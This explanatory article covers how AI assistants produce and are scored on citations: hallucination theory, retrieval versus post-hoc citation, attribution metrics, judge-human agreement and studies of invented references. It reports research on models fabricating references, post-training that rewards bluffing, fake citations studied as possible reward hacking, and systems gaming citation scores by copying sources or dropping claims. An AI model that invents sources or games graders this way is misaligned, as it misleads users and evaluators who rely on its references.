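# Effects of citation and source-attribution requirements on AI assistant accuracy and trust

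## What it means for an AI assistant to cite a source

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language. Many assistants attach citations, which are pointers from a statement to a named source, such as a link, a numbered note or a bibliographic reference. Attribution is slightly broader and means tying a statement to a source that supposedly supports it, with or without a link. The instruction to cite can come from users who ask for sources, companies that write the request into products built on a model, or developers who train their models to cite. It can change how accurate an answer is, how confident it sounds and how much readers believe it, and it may affect each differently.

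### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which engineers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing a text plausibly. Its parameters hold patterns rather than documents it can look up. Some patterns are strong enough to reproduce a famous sentence word for word, while others are only good enough to produce text with the right general form.

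Researchers call a model's fluent falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a wrong title, including "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning," which would look plausible in a bibliography.

Their explanation compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. For a base model they prove that

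err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the error rate one gets by using the model's probabilities to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half random plausible errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. Take a stranger's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing marks out the right date, the sorting is little better than a coin toss, and the lower bound on false output climbs towards 100%. Facts that appear only once are also a problem: if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

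References to books and articles fit this account less well. A well-known paper appears in many bibliographies, and Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason why pretraining should lead a model to invent facts that recur in this way. Models still invent references, so part of the cause may lie in the stage after pretraining.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Engineers typically show the model examples of good answers, then collect judgments about which of two answers people prefer, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but it can also reward bluffing. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong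 answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to this scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test a similar idea about references, that a grader who does not check citations will rate an invented one as highly as a real one, so training on such grades would favour both equally.

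### Three ways a citation can come about

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether microwaving food destroys most of its nutrients, and wants a source. The assistant may produce a citation in quite different ways, and the citation can appear as the same small blue number in each case.

The assistant may answer closed-book, from what the model learned in training, without search or supplied documents. The model writes that microwaving does little harm, then generates a reference the same way it generated that sentence, with a surname common in nutrition research, a likely year, a title containing "microwave" and "retention", and a journal. These pieces may add up to a real record if a suitable paper appeared often enough in the training text, but the model can fill every slot even if it did not. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews early work by Walters and Wilder, who noticed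 that invented references often joined real authors to fictitious titles, as one would expect of text assembled from plausible parts. The problem persists in newer models. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models released this year, working without web search, fabricated 35.3% of the references requested.

With retrieval, the software fetches documents and places them in the model's input before or while it answers. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked almost exactly this microwave question of GopherCite, a research system from the AI company DeepMind. GopherCite ran a Google search and read text from a page called "Microwave cooking: Does it really strip nutrients and ruin our health?" It answered no, added that microwaving might even help food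 keep its nutrients, and quoted a passage from the page as evidence. The source exists, since the software fetched it, but the answer can still fail to match the passage. The page had "usually" in one sentence and "in some cases" in the next, and human raters marked GopherCite's answer as supported even though it dropped both qualifiers.

With post-hoc citation, the model first writes its answer from memory, and a second step then searches for a source to go with each sentence.

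Whether a model cites sources while writing or afterwards affects quality, though the evidence on how much is mixed. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) compared the two approaches on everyday "how" and "why" questions, using the ChatGPT of the time. When the model read five retrieved passages first, its answers covered 12.0% of the claims in a reference answer, and the cited passages fully supported 51.1% of its statements. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, coverage rose to 18.6% but full support fell to 15.5%. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), which mostly used a small open model, found better support with post-hoc citation. Two library annotators checked whether the evidence backed every claim in an answer, and it did in 78% of cases with post-hoc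 methods and 69% with citations written alongside the text. However, several of these post-hoc methods also verified the draft against the retrieved evidence, which may help explain why the two studies' results differ.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and sorted them into "parametric" (closed-book) attribution and "non-parametric" attribution, which draws on outside documents. Of the non-parametric approaches, 58% retrieved documents before writing, 18% searched afterwards, 20% used documents the user pasted in, and 4% let the model start a search partway through its answer. Current products fit these categories less neatly. With OpenAI's *Web search* tool, a model can search, open a page, look for a phrase in it and refine the next search based on what it found. It can also answer without searching, in which case any reference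 it writes is closed-book.

### Who asks for citations, and why

AI models receive instructions from several parties, and the models' makers rank those instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer (a customer who builds an application on the model), then the user's, and last a set of default guidelines that context alone can override. Text from a web page has no authority of its own. A developer can therefore require sources in every answer through a standing prompt that users never see, and a user who doesn't want them may be unable to turn them off.

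A user may ask for a source to check the answer, or in the hope that asking will produce a better one. That hope is somewhat reasonable when the model has documents to work from, since a sentence that needs a citation should stay close to the cited passage. It is much harder to see why asking would help closed-book, when the model has no documents, because the request gives it one more thing to get right and no new information.

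Developers want citations to reduce errors and leave a record that somebody can audit. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for companies building on its Claude models, recommends having the model cite a quote for each claim or, in a stricter form of post-hoc citation, having it look for supporting quotes after drafting and withdraw any claim for which it finds none. Developers also want their customers' confidence. When Anthropic (2025) launched a feature that built citing into the model's interface, so that developers no longer needed elaborate prompts to get citations, it quoted the head of product for a Thomson Reuters legal assistant. He said the assistant had to cite its work to be trustworthy and useful to practising lawyers, and that the feature "strengthens trust in AI-generated content".

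The companies that make AI assistants share these aims and have some of their own. OpenAI's search tool adds inline citations by default, and OpenAI requires developers who display the results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. A visible link credits whoever wrote the page and lets the reader open it. It also makes the answer look researched, a benefit that, unlike the others, doesn't depend on anyone clicking.

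### WebGPT, GopherCite and what followed

Developers began training models to cite sources partly to make the models' answers easier to grade. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only web browser by issuing commands to search, click, scroll or quote (Nakano, Hilton et al., *WebGPT*, 2021). Each quote was saved with the page's title and domain, and when browsing ended the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotes. The training data were about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The references were included to help people make those comparisons, because a contractor cannot easily tell whether a claim about, say, mortgage law is true, but can tell fairly quickly whether a quoted passage supports it.

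Graders preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. But Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to pick references that graders would find convincing, even where these did not fairly reflect the evidence. They also noted that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations, and that readers might rely on the answers too much.

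GopherCite followed in 2022 with a stricter format. Each answer consisted of a claim, a document title and a verbatim quote, and the software could restrict the model's output to ensure that the quote matched the document exactly. Raters judged 80% of the answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported, compared with 67% for a set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

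Both systems were research projects and are no longer current. By 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the start-up Perplexity were giving the public answers that linked to web pages. Search with inline citations has since become a standard component that developers can get from OpenAI, Microsoft or xAI, the maker of Grok.

### Four questions about a citation

When an AI assistant cites a source for a claim, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the model used the source in writing it. People often treat these as the same question, but answering yes to one settles little about the others.

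Whether a cited source exists is the easiest part of a citation to check. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports written by AI, includes a report that relied on an official-sounding "Public Data Management Regulation", which the checkers could not match to any valid legal document. Software can largely rule out this kind of failure when the developer supplies the documents. Anthropic, for example, guarantees only that the citations its feature produces point to those documents, not that the documents support the claims.

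Support means that the cited text, read on its own, backs the statement. Metrics such as citation recall and citation precision measure this. A real source may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three recent models answered open questions in biomedicine, and nearly all the papers and trials they cited were real. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% did not support it at all. Two AI judges rated the citations, and the second put the last figure at 10.6%.

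An answer can be supported by its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong or the model may take it too literally. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to mislead models, raters found 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues attributed this partly to the requirement to quote a source, since hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of assistants with web search, contrasts false claims attributed to authoritative sources with faithful reports of unsuitable sources. Checking only whether the source supports the claim would catch the first problem but miss the second.

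Whether the model used the source, which researchers call citation faithfulness, is the hardest of the four to establish because the cited page cannot show how the model produced the answer. A purely post-hoc citation is added after the answer is written, so the model cannot have used the source to write it. With retrieval, it is often unclear whether the model did. GopherCite had the documents in its input from the start, but it wrote the claim before choosing a quote to support it, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quote reflected the reason for the claim. Uncited pages can also influence an answer. OpenAI's search tool often consults more pages than it cites, and developers have to request the full list separately. A real page that supports a true sentence may be enough for someone who only wants to know about microwaves. Faithfulness matters more to a reader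 who checks one citation, finds it sound, and then trusts the rest of the answer without checking it. If the software attached that page afterwards, the check shows that one sentence was right but reveals very little about where the others came from.

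## How attribution is measured

Most published citation scores measure whether the cited sources support the statements in an answer. To compute one, an evaluator breaks the answer into statements, decides which of them need a source, obtains the cited pages and compares each statement with them. Checking whether the statements are true requires a separate test. Evaluators' choices in these steps can change the score considerably, so two studies that both report "citation recall" may not have measured quite the same thing.

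### From an answer to checkable statements

Evaluators usually measure attribution sentence by sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* introduced a benchmark, or standard test, called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), which splits each answer into sentences, or into separate items when the answer is a list. Software can easily split text this way, but a sentence may contain more than one claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give the example of a sentence about cups with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". A citation that follows two sentences is ambiguous because it may apply to both or only to the second.

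The evaluator then has to decide which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another. They exempt only things like an assistant's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. ALCE counts every sentence, on the grounds that nearly all of them carry information. Some recent studies let a language model decide. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) first asks a model whether each sentence needs a citation and discards those that don't. These choices affect the score because every uncited statement that is counted lowers it.

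The next check is whether the cited source exists. ALCE restricts systems to a fixed collection of passages, so every passage they cite exists. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the same. On the open web, software can request the cited link and see whether the server reports success. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, ran this check on a long report in which they had planted factual errors and misleading citations. Of its citations, 98.4% had working links, but only 18.4% supported the claim beside them. The support rate would be much higher for ordinary answers. If a reference has no link, checking that it exists requires a search of bibliographic databases.

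A working link can lead to a page that is on the right subject but does not support the claim. One error planted in that report was the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to an online calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Leung and colleagues therefore score relevance and support separately, as does *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), whose method they build on.

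### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most widely used definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under its core test, a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s".

Annotators have to account for context when they check whether a source supports a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". To check this reply, the annotator has to restate it so that it means the same thing without the conversation, as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Linguists call such a restatement an explicature. A Wikipedia passage gives Harrison's birth date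 as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement counts as attributable to the passage because a reader can work out his age from those dates, even though the passage never mentions it. The definition of attribution also specifies the time at which a statement is made, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

A sentence meets the AIS standard if the system supplies a source with it, it is understandable in context, it can be restated as a declarative sentence that stands alone, and that restatement passes the "according to" test. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators work in two stages. Annotators first say whether they understand the answer without seeing the source, so that they can't use the source to make sense of an unclear sentence. They then see the source and say whether it supports all the information in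 the answer. They answer "no" if the wording is misleading, context is missing or a detail is even slightly altered.

Five annotators judged each example because people can reasonably disagree about whether a source supports an answer. For example, a source might list the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, while the answer gives the correct total, 558 minutes, as the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Accepting that answer requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy, which some annotators won't know, and assuming that every figure refers to the cinema version.

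AIS deliberately leaves truth aside. Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as a given and leave its quality to other measures.

### Citation recall, precision and F1

ALCE and Liu and colleagues turned the AIS idea into scores for whole answers. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the text P fully supports the statement s, and 0 if it does not. For a statement s with a set of citations C, ALCE defines

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

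where φ(C, s) looks at all the cited passages joined together. The citation recall of the answer is the average over its statements.

Citation precision looks at the citations one at a time. A citation c counts as irrelevant if both of these hold:

(a) φ(c, s) = 0

(b) φ(C without c, s) = 1

In words, c cannot support the statement alone, and the other citations can support it without c. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average over all citations in the answer. ALCE reports the two scores side by side. Liu and colleagues also combine them in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low:

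F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Take an answer with five statements that need support.

| Statement | Cites | Do its sources support it? | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | A and B | Only together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | C | No | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | Nothing | – | 0 | – |
| 5 | Nothing | – | 0 | – |

Recall is 2/5 = 0.40 and precision is 3/4 = 0.75, so F1 is 0.60/1.15, or about 0.52. Both citations on the second statement count toward precision, because A and B support it together but neither does alone. If the assistant had added an off-topic source D to the first statement, D would be irrelevant, because A supports that statement without it. Precision would drop to 3/5 and recall would stay the same.

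If A is a newspaper article that gives a wrong date, and the assistant repeats it, the first statement is false and the second, which rests partly on A, may be false too. Recall, precision and F1 stay the same, because A still contains what the assistant took from it. They would also stay the same if the assistant had written everything from memory and attached A afterwards. Detecting that requires experiments on the model itself.

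The same answer scores differently under other rules. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Assessors read only the first citation on each sentence, because reading them all would cost too much. If A alone partly supports the second statement, the five statements earn 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 points. Weighted recall is then 1.5/5 = 0.30, and weighted precision, which leaves out the uncited statements, is 1.5/3 = 0.50. The resulting F1 is about 0.38 instead of 0.52.

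### Scoring truth separately

An evaluator needs something besides an answer's citations to check whether the answer is right. ALCE uses reference answers. For factual questions, software looks for the known short answers in the assistant's answer. For "how" and "why" questions, a language model extracts three claims from a human-written answer, and a second model checks how many of them appear in the assistant's answer. This measures coverage better than truth, since an answer could contain all three claims and still include a false one.

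*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, uses an automated checker to judge each claim's citation and factual accuracy separately. The citation verdict is based only on the pages the report originally cited, while the factual verdict can use any evidence the evaluators have collected. In the worked example, the first statement is false but well cited, and the third is badly cited but could turn out to be true. *DREAM* (2026), which categorizes the measures in existing report benchmarks, makes the same distinction.

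Correctness and citation scores can rank models in opposite orders. In *MMLONGCITE*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked 28 models questions about long documents, images and videos and required them to cite specific passages, pictures or video frames. On the video questions, Seed-2.0-Pro scored 82.9 out of 100 for correctness and 54.6 for citation F1, while Gemma-4-E4B scored 45.5 and 65.0.

### Replacing the human raters

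Checking every sentence against its cited page by hand is slow, so software now does most of this work, and people mostly check the software's results. One kind of software is an entailment model, which developers train on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first text, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. ALCE uses an entailment model called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. The model takes the cited passages as the premise and the assistant's sentence as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the passages imply the sentence.

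The alternative is a language-model judge, an ordinary large language model given written grading instructions. The TREC 2024 organisers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one statement and one cited passage at a time and asked it to answer "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". The instructions suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the statement, as in the AIS test.

Researchers validate either kind by having people label a sample and comparing the results. Raw agreement can flatter a judge when one label dominates, so many studies report Cohen's kappa:

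κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 80% of citations supported, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An observed agreement of 84% then gives a κ of only 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In ALCE's own validation, TRUE matched human raters on 85.1% of recall decisions (κ = 0.70) and 77.6% of precision decisions (κ = 0.53). Its averages over a whole system were much closer to the human ones. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74.7% according to human raters and 75.3% according to TRUE. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so TRUE is more useful for comparing systems than for checking a particular citation.

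Much of the disagreement between ALCE's automatic scores and human raters comes from partial support, which TRUE cannot register because it outputs only yes or no. Suppose a statement has three citations. The first supports half of the statement, and the other two together support all of it. ALCE's rule marks the first as irrelevant, although a reader might well find it useful. When the software flagged a citation as irrelevant, human raters agreed only 66.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues used human raters, who could recognise partial support, and counted a partly supporting citation if the sources together supported the whole statement and no single source did so alone.

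Paraphrase causes errors too, especially for simple methods that count shared words. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) mixed the passages behind each sentence with decoys that shared many of its words. A word-overlap score ranked a decoy first 22.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a score that compares meanings numerically. Language models make subtler mistakes. One answer in the TREC data mentioned partners who reportedly took advantage of Taylor Swift's naivety. The cited magazine reported that Swift felt John Mayer had done so. The organisers thought this fully supported the sentence, but GPT-4o rated the support as partial. GPT-4o also rated support too high when it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

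Ding and colleagues' main finding is that a scorer that does well on one kind of answer may do poorly on another. They used AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a supported statement above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims and 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, a simpler measure of similarity between texts, scored 0.69 and 0.91 on the same two sets. An entailment model built specifically to check claims against documents was more consistent, scoring 0.88 and 0.85. Length does not fully explain the first entailment model's drop, because it scored highest of the scorers on another set of long answers.

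No judge can assess a paywalled page that the software could not fetch. *CompareDR* instructs its checker to record "insufficient material", not a contradiction, when a download fails. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of research reports from the Allen Institute for AI, can award half credit when only the title of a source is available. These rules affect scores. A report with ten citations, of which six check out, two fail and two are behind a paywall, has a precision of 60% if the evaluator counts the paywalled pages as failures, 70% if it gives them half credit and 75% if it excludes them.

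### How well judges agree with people

The largest comparison, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), collected almost 11,000 human judgments on answers from 45 systems. When assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label as they did, out of three options, 56% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% on another set of topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, though some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to it. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the from-scratch cases, compared with 35% for the human assessors. The two still ranked the 45 systems similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.79.

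Thakur and colleagues had another person reread 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the human assessor disagreed. In the from-scratch condition, this reader sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence giving Swift's and Joe Jonas's ages as 19, although the passage listed both ages. Assessors also sometimes accepted claims that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they already believed them. One extra reader is weak evidence that GPT-4o was the better judge, but human labels clearly contain errors too.

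More recent language-model judges agree closely with people when the comparison is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators compared 70 clinical claims with word-for-word quotes offered as evidence. Their κ with the judge was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their κ with each other. Both accepted all 30 pairs the judge had labeled fully supported, and most disagreements involved those it had labeled partly supported. *LegalCiteTrust*, which grades whether legal citations exist, are represented accurately in the answer and apply, found a κ of 0.82 between its judge and an expert.

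Automated judges agree less with people on harder material. Leung and colleagues tested eight language models, from cheap to expensive, on the 624 citations in their deliberately tricky report. The models' κ with the human-reviewed labels for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in accuracy were too small to show that any model was better than the others. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, checked the ScholarQA-CS2 judge against people with advanced degrees. On the same claims, the judge and the experts agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and the judge was usually more lenient. In an earlier round, agreement on recall was lower when the experts had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately, than when they had picked questions close to their field. Hwang and colleagues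 suggest that people who know a literature deeply have firmer views about how much support a claim needs.

Model judges are sometimes stricter than human annotators. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Three judges in that study agreed with one annotator 90% to 95% of the time and with the other 80% to 90%, on different samples of claims. Agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which human annotates the claims, and citation scores from different judges are not comparable.

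Taking a vote among several judges does not solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging judges with different thresholds does not show which threshold is right, and that only human reference labels can. Models may also share mistakes. On the from-scratch disputes at TREC, a second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o (κ = 0.60) and disagreed with the human assessors more often than chance (κ = −0.20). Ding and colleagues found that two 2026 models from different companies agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people.

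### How to score well without answering well

A system can get high citation scores by copying a source and citing it, even if it answers the question poorly. The ALCE paper tested its benchmark on a hypothetical system that pasted in the top search result as its answer and cited it. Citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, while ChatGPT, which wrote its own answers from five passages, had a recall of 73.6%. The pasted passages were unnaturally long, so the system scored poorly on fluency. But a second hypothetical system, which pasted in only the first two sentences, scored 98.7% on both citation measures and slightly higher than ChatGPT on fluency. Only the correctness measure revealed the problem, with a score of 18.9% compared with ChatGPT's 40.4%.

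Something similar may have happened in real products. Liu and colleagues studied four commercial search assistants in early 2023 and found that those with higher citation precision tended to give answers that raters considered less useful (r = −0.96). They suspect some of the products copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which keeps the citations accurate but adds sentences that have little to do with the question. Four products are too few to confirm this.

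A system can also raise its score by making fewer claims. If the assistant in the worked example deletes its last three statements, recall becomes 2/2, precision 3/3 and F1 a perfect 1.00, even though source A is still wrong. Deleting them may improve the answer, since nothing supported them, but the score would be the same if one of them had been what the user wanted to know. Adding citations indiscriminately can also raise recall, and citation precision is meant to detect this.

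Developers can unintentionally inflate an automatic score by using it to select answers. ALCE sampled four ChatGPT answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall by 8.6 percentage points according to the software but by 4.6 points according to human raters. On another, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points, respectively. The citations did improve, but part of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the software scored too high.

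Leung and colleagues point out that judges with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in how often they accept bad citations and reject good ones. A model trained with a lenient judge would be repeatedly rewarded for bad citations, so they recommend measuring a judge's bias before using that judge in training.

### Measuring long research reports

Since 2025, much of the work on measurement has shifted to "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with many citations. A report can correctly cite every sentence without answering the question, so newer benchmarks also score completeness. The TREC 2025 organisers posed questions several sentences long, such as one about sport that covered athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business. Models and assessors listed the facts a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and marked the essential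 ones as vital. The main completeness score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully covers, so leaving out difficult claims can lower this score.

ScholarQA-CS2 averages citation recall and precision with two other scores: coverage of the points an answer needs, and the share of paragraphs that address the question. Its designers added the last score because they found that these systems strayed off topic more often than they invented things. *DEER* (2025) also assesses the quality of the sources and whether a report relies too heavily on a few of them. These checks cover some of what AIS left out, but a varied list of reputable sources can still contain an error.

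Hirsch and colleagues use citation scores to find where attribution errors arise in deep research systems. These systems typically divide the work among several language model agents. One agent searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A claim can lose its citation whenever one agent passes work to another. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with its input and distinguish four faults: content that nothing in the input supports, reliance on uncited input, a missing citation, and citations that cover only part of the claim. On 50 sentences, their method matched human labels 76% of the time (κ = 0.62), compared with a κ of 0.71 between the human annotators.

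In reports by AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the faulty sentences were traced to the orchestrator. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's faults were unsupported content. In the rest, it had material to back the claim but mishandled the citation or relied on notes without citations. Low citation recall therefore doesn't show whether the system invented a claim or lost track of its source. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material, and giving it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes, raised citation recall by about 5%.

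## Asking for references when the model cannot search

An assistant that cannot search has to write every reference from memory. Researchers have tested open models with and without an instruction to cite, and the instruction led to invented references in far more answers. Its effect on the rest of the answer is less clear, because most of these studies check only the references.

### Early counts

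Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers of the kind first-year students write, on topics such as Stonehenge and Brexit. The prompt required at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then searched Google Scholar, library catalogues and publishers' websites for the 636 works cited. Of GPT-3.5's references, 55% did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error, most often in the year, volume or page numbers. GPT-4 invented 8% of the books it cited, but 70% of the 23 book chapters.

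Walters and Wilder reviewed six earlier studies, which had found fabrication rates from 17% to 94%, and 51% overall. There was no comparison with answers to the same questions without a request for references, so the effect of the request can't be determined from these figures. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M.Z. Naser made that comparison by giving ten commercial models the same topics with and without the request. None of the 3,030 answers written without it contained a formal citation. With it, the share of references that Naser's software could not confirm ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). The difference is partly a matter of definition, because an answer without references can't contain an invented one, though it can still contain false statements.

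### Checking references against databases

Fabrication rates depend on how researchers look for the works. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used a typical automated method. Their software searches two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, for records resembling the reference and scores each candidate:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

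Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement on the year (1 if exact, 0.5 if one year off, otherwise 0) and v the similarity of the journal or conference names. Each runs from 0 to 1. A reference counts as existing if its best candidate scores at least 0.85, as unresolved if it scores from 0.60 up to 0.85, and as fabricated if it scores below 0.60 or the search finds nothing. Suppose a model gives a real title and journal but invents all the authors and is one year off. The score is 0.60 + 0 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.725, so the reference is unresolved.

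Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand. The software had correctly labelled 31 of the 32 it marked as existing and 29 of the 33 it marked as fabricated. Of the 35 it left unresolved, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. Counting only the references labelled "fabricated" therefore probably understates how many were invented.

Software can also class real references as invented, because no database is complete. Naser had a model with web search look for 75 references that his software had classed as hallucinated, and it found 8. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) notes that typing and matching errors left some references in published papers without a database match long before language models existed. It therefore uses the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and attributes only the excess to language models. This method estimates how common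 invented references are across a body of literature, but an editor can't use it to identify which references in a given paper are invented.

### Testing the request itself

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, by Zain Naboulsi, reports the most detailed experiment on asking for references. Naboulsi asked the same models the same questions with different instructions, and publicly registered his predictions and analysis plan before any model answered.

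The 900 questions were divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works or cases, which a capable model should be able to cite correctly. Another third concerned real but obscure ones, with 2 to 49 citations. The rest were unanswerable because the work or case did not exist. To make sure of this, Naboulsi searched for each invented title in scholarly and legal databases and rejected it if he found anything close.

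He put the questions to twelve checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three open model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family included a base model, a version trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), a version further trained on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and the final release.

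Every checkpoint answered every question under four conditions, for a total of 43,200 answers:

- **Neutral:** the question alone.
- **Citations expected:** a request for "at least two academic citations", with authors, year, title, and venue or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).
- **Length-matched:** a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, with no mention of sources.
- **Abstention permitted:** a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.

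The length-matched prompt controls for answer length. A model asked for references may write more, and a longer answer can contain more invented ones. If length alone explained the fabrication, asking for a long answer should produce about as much of it as asking for citations.

Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its references was invented, and as clean if it had no references. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. These are estimates from a statistical model that weights fields and kinds of question equally. The raw rates also rose in post-trained models, from 39.5% to 68.9%, and fell in base models, from 15.8% to 2.5%.

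Base models rarely cite, so the fall does not mean that they are more careful. Across all four prompts, only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a reference, compared with 76.3% for the final release. For the Tülu 3 families, the figures were about 20% and over 80%. When asked for citations, these base models mostly stopped giving any.

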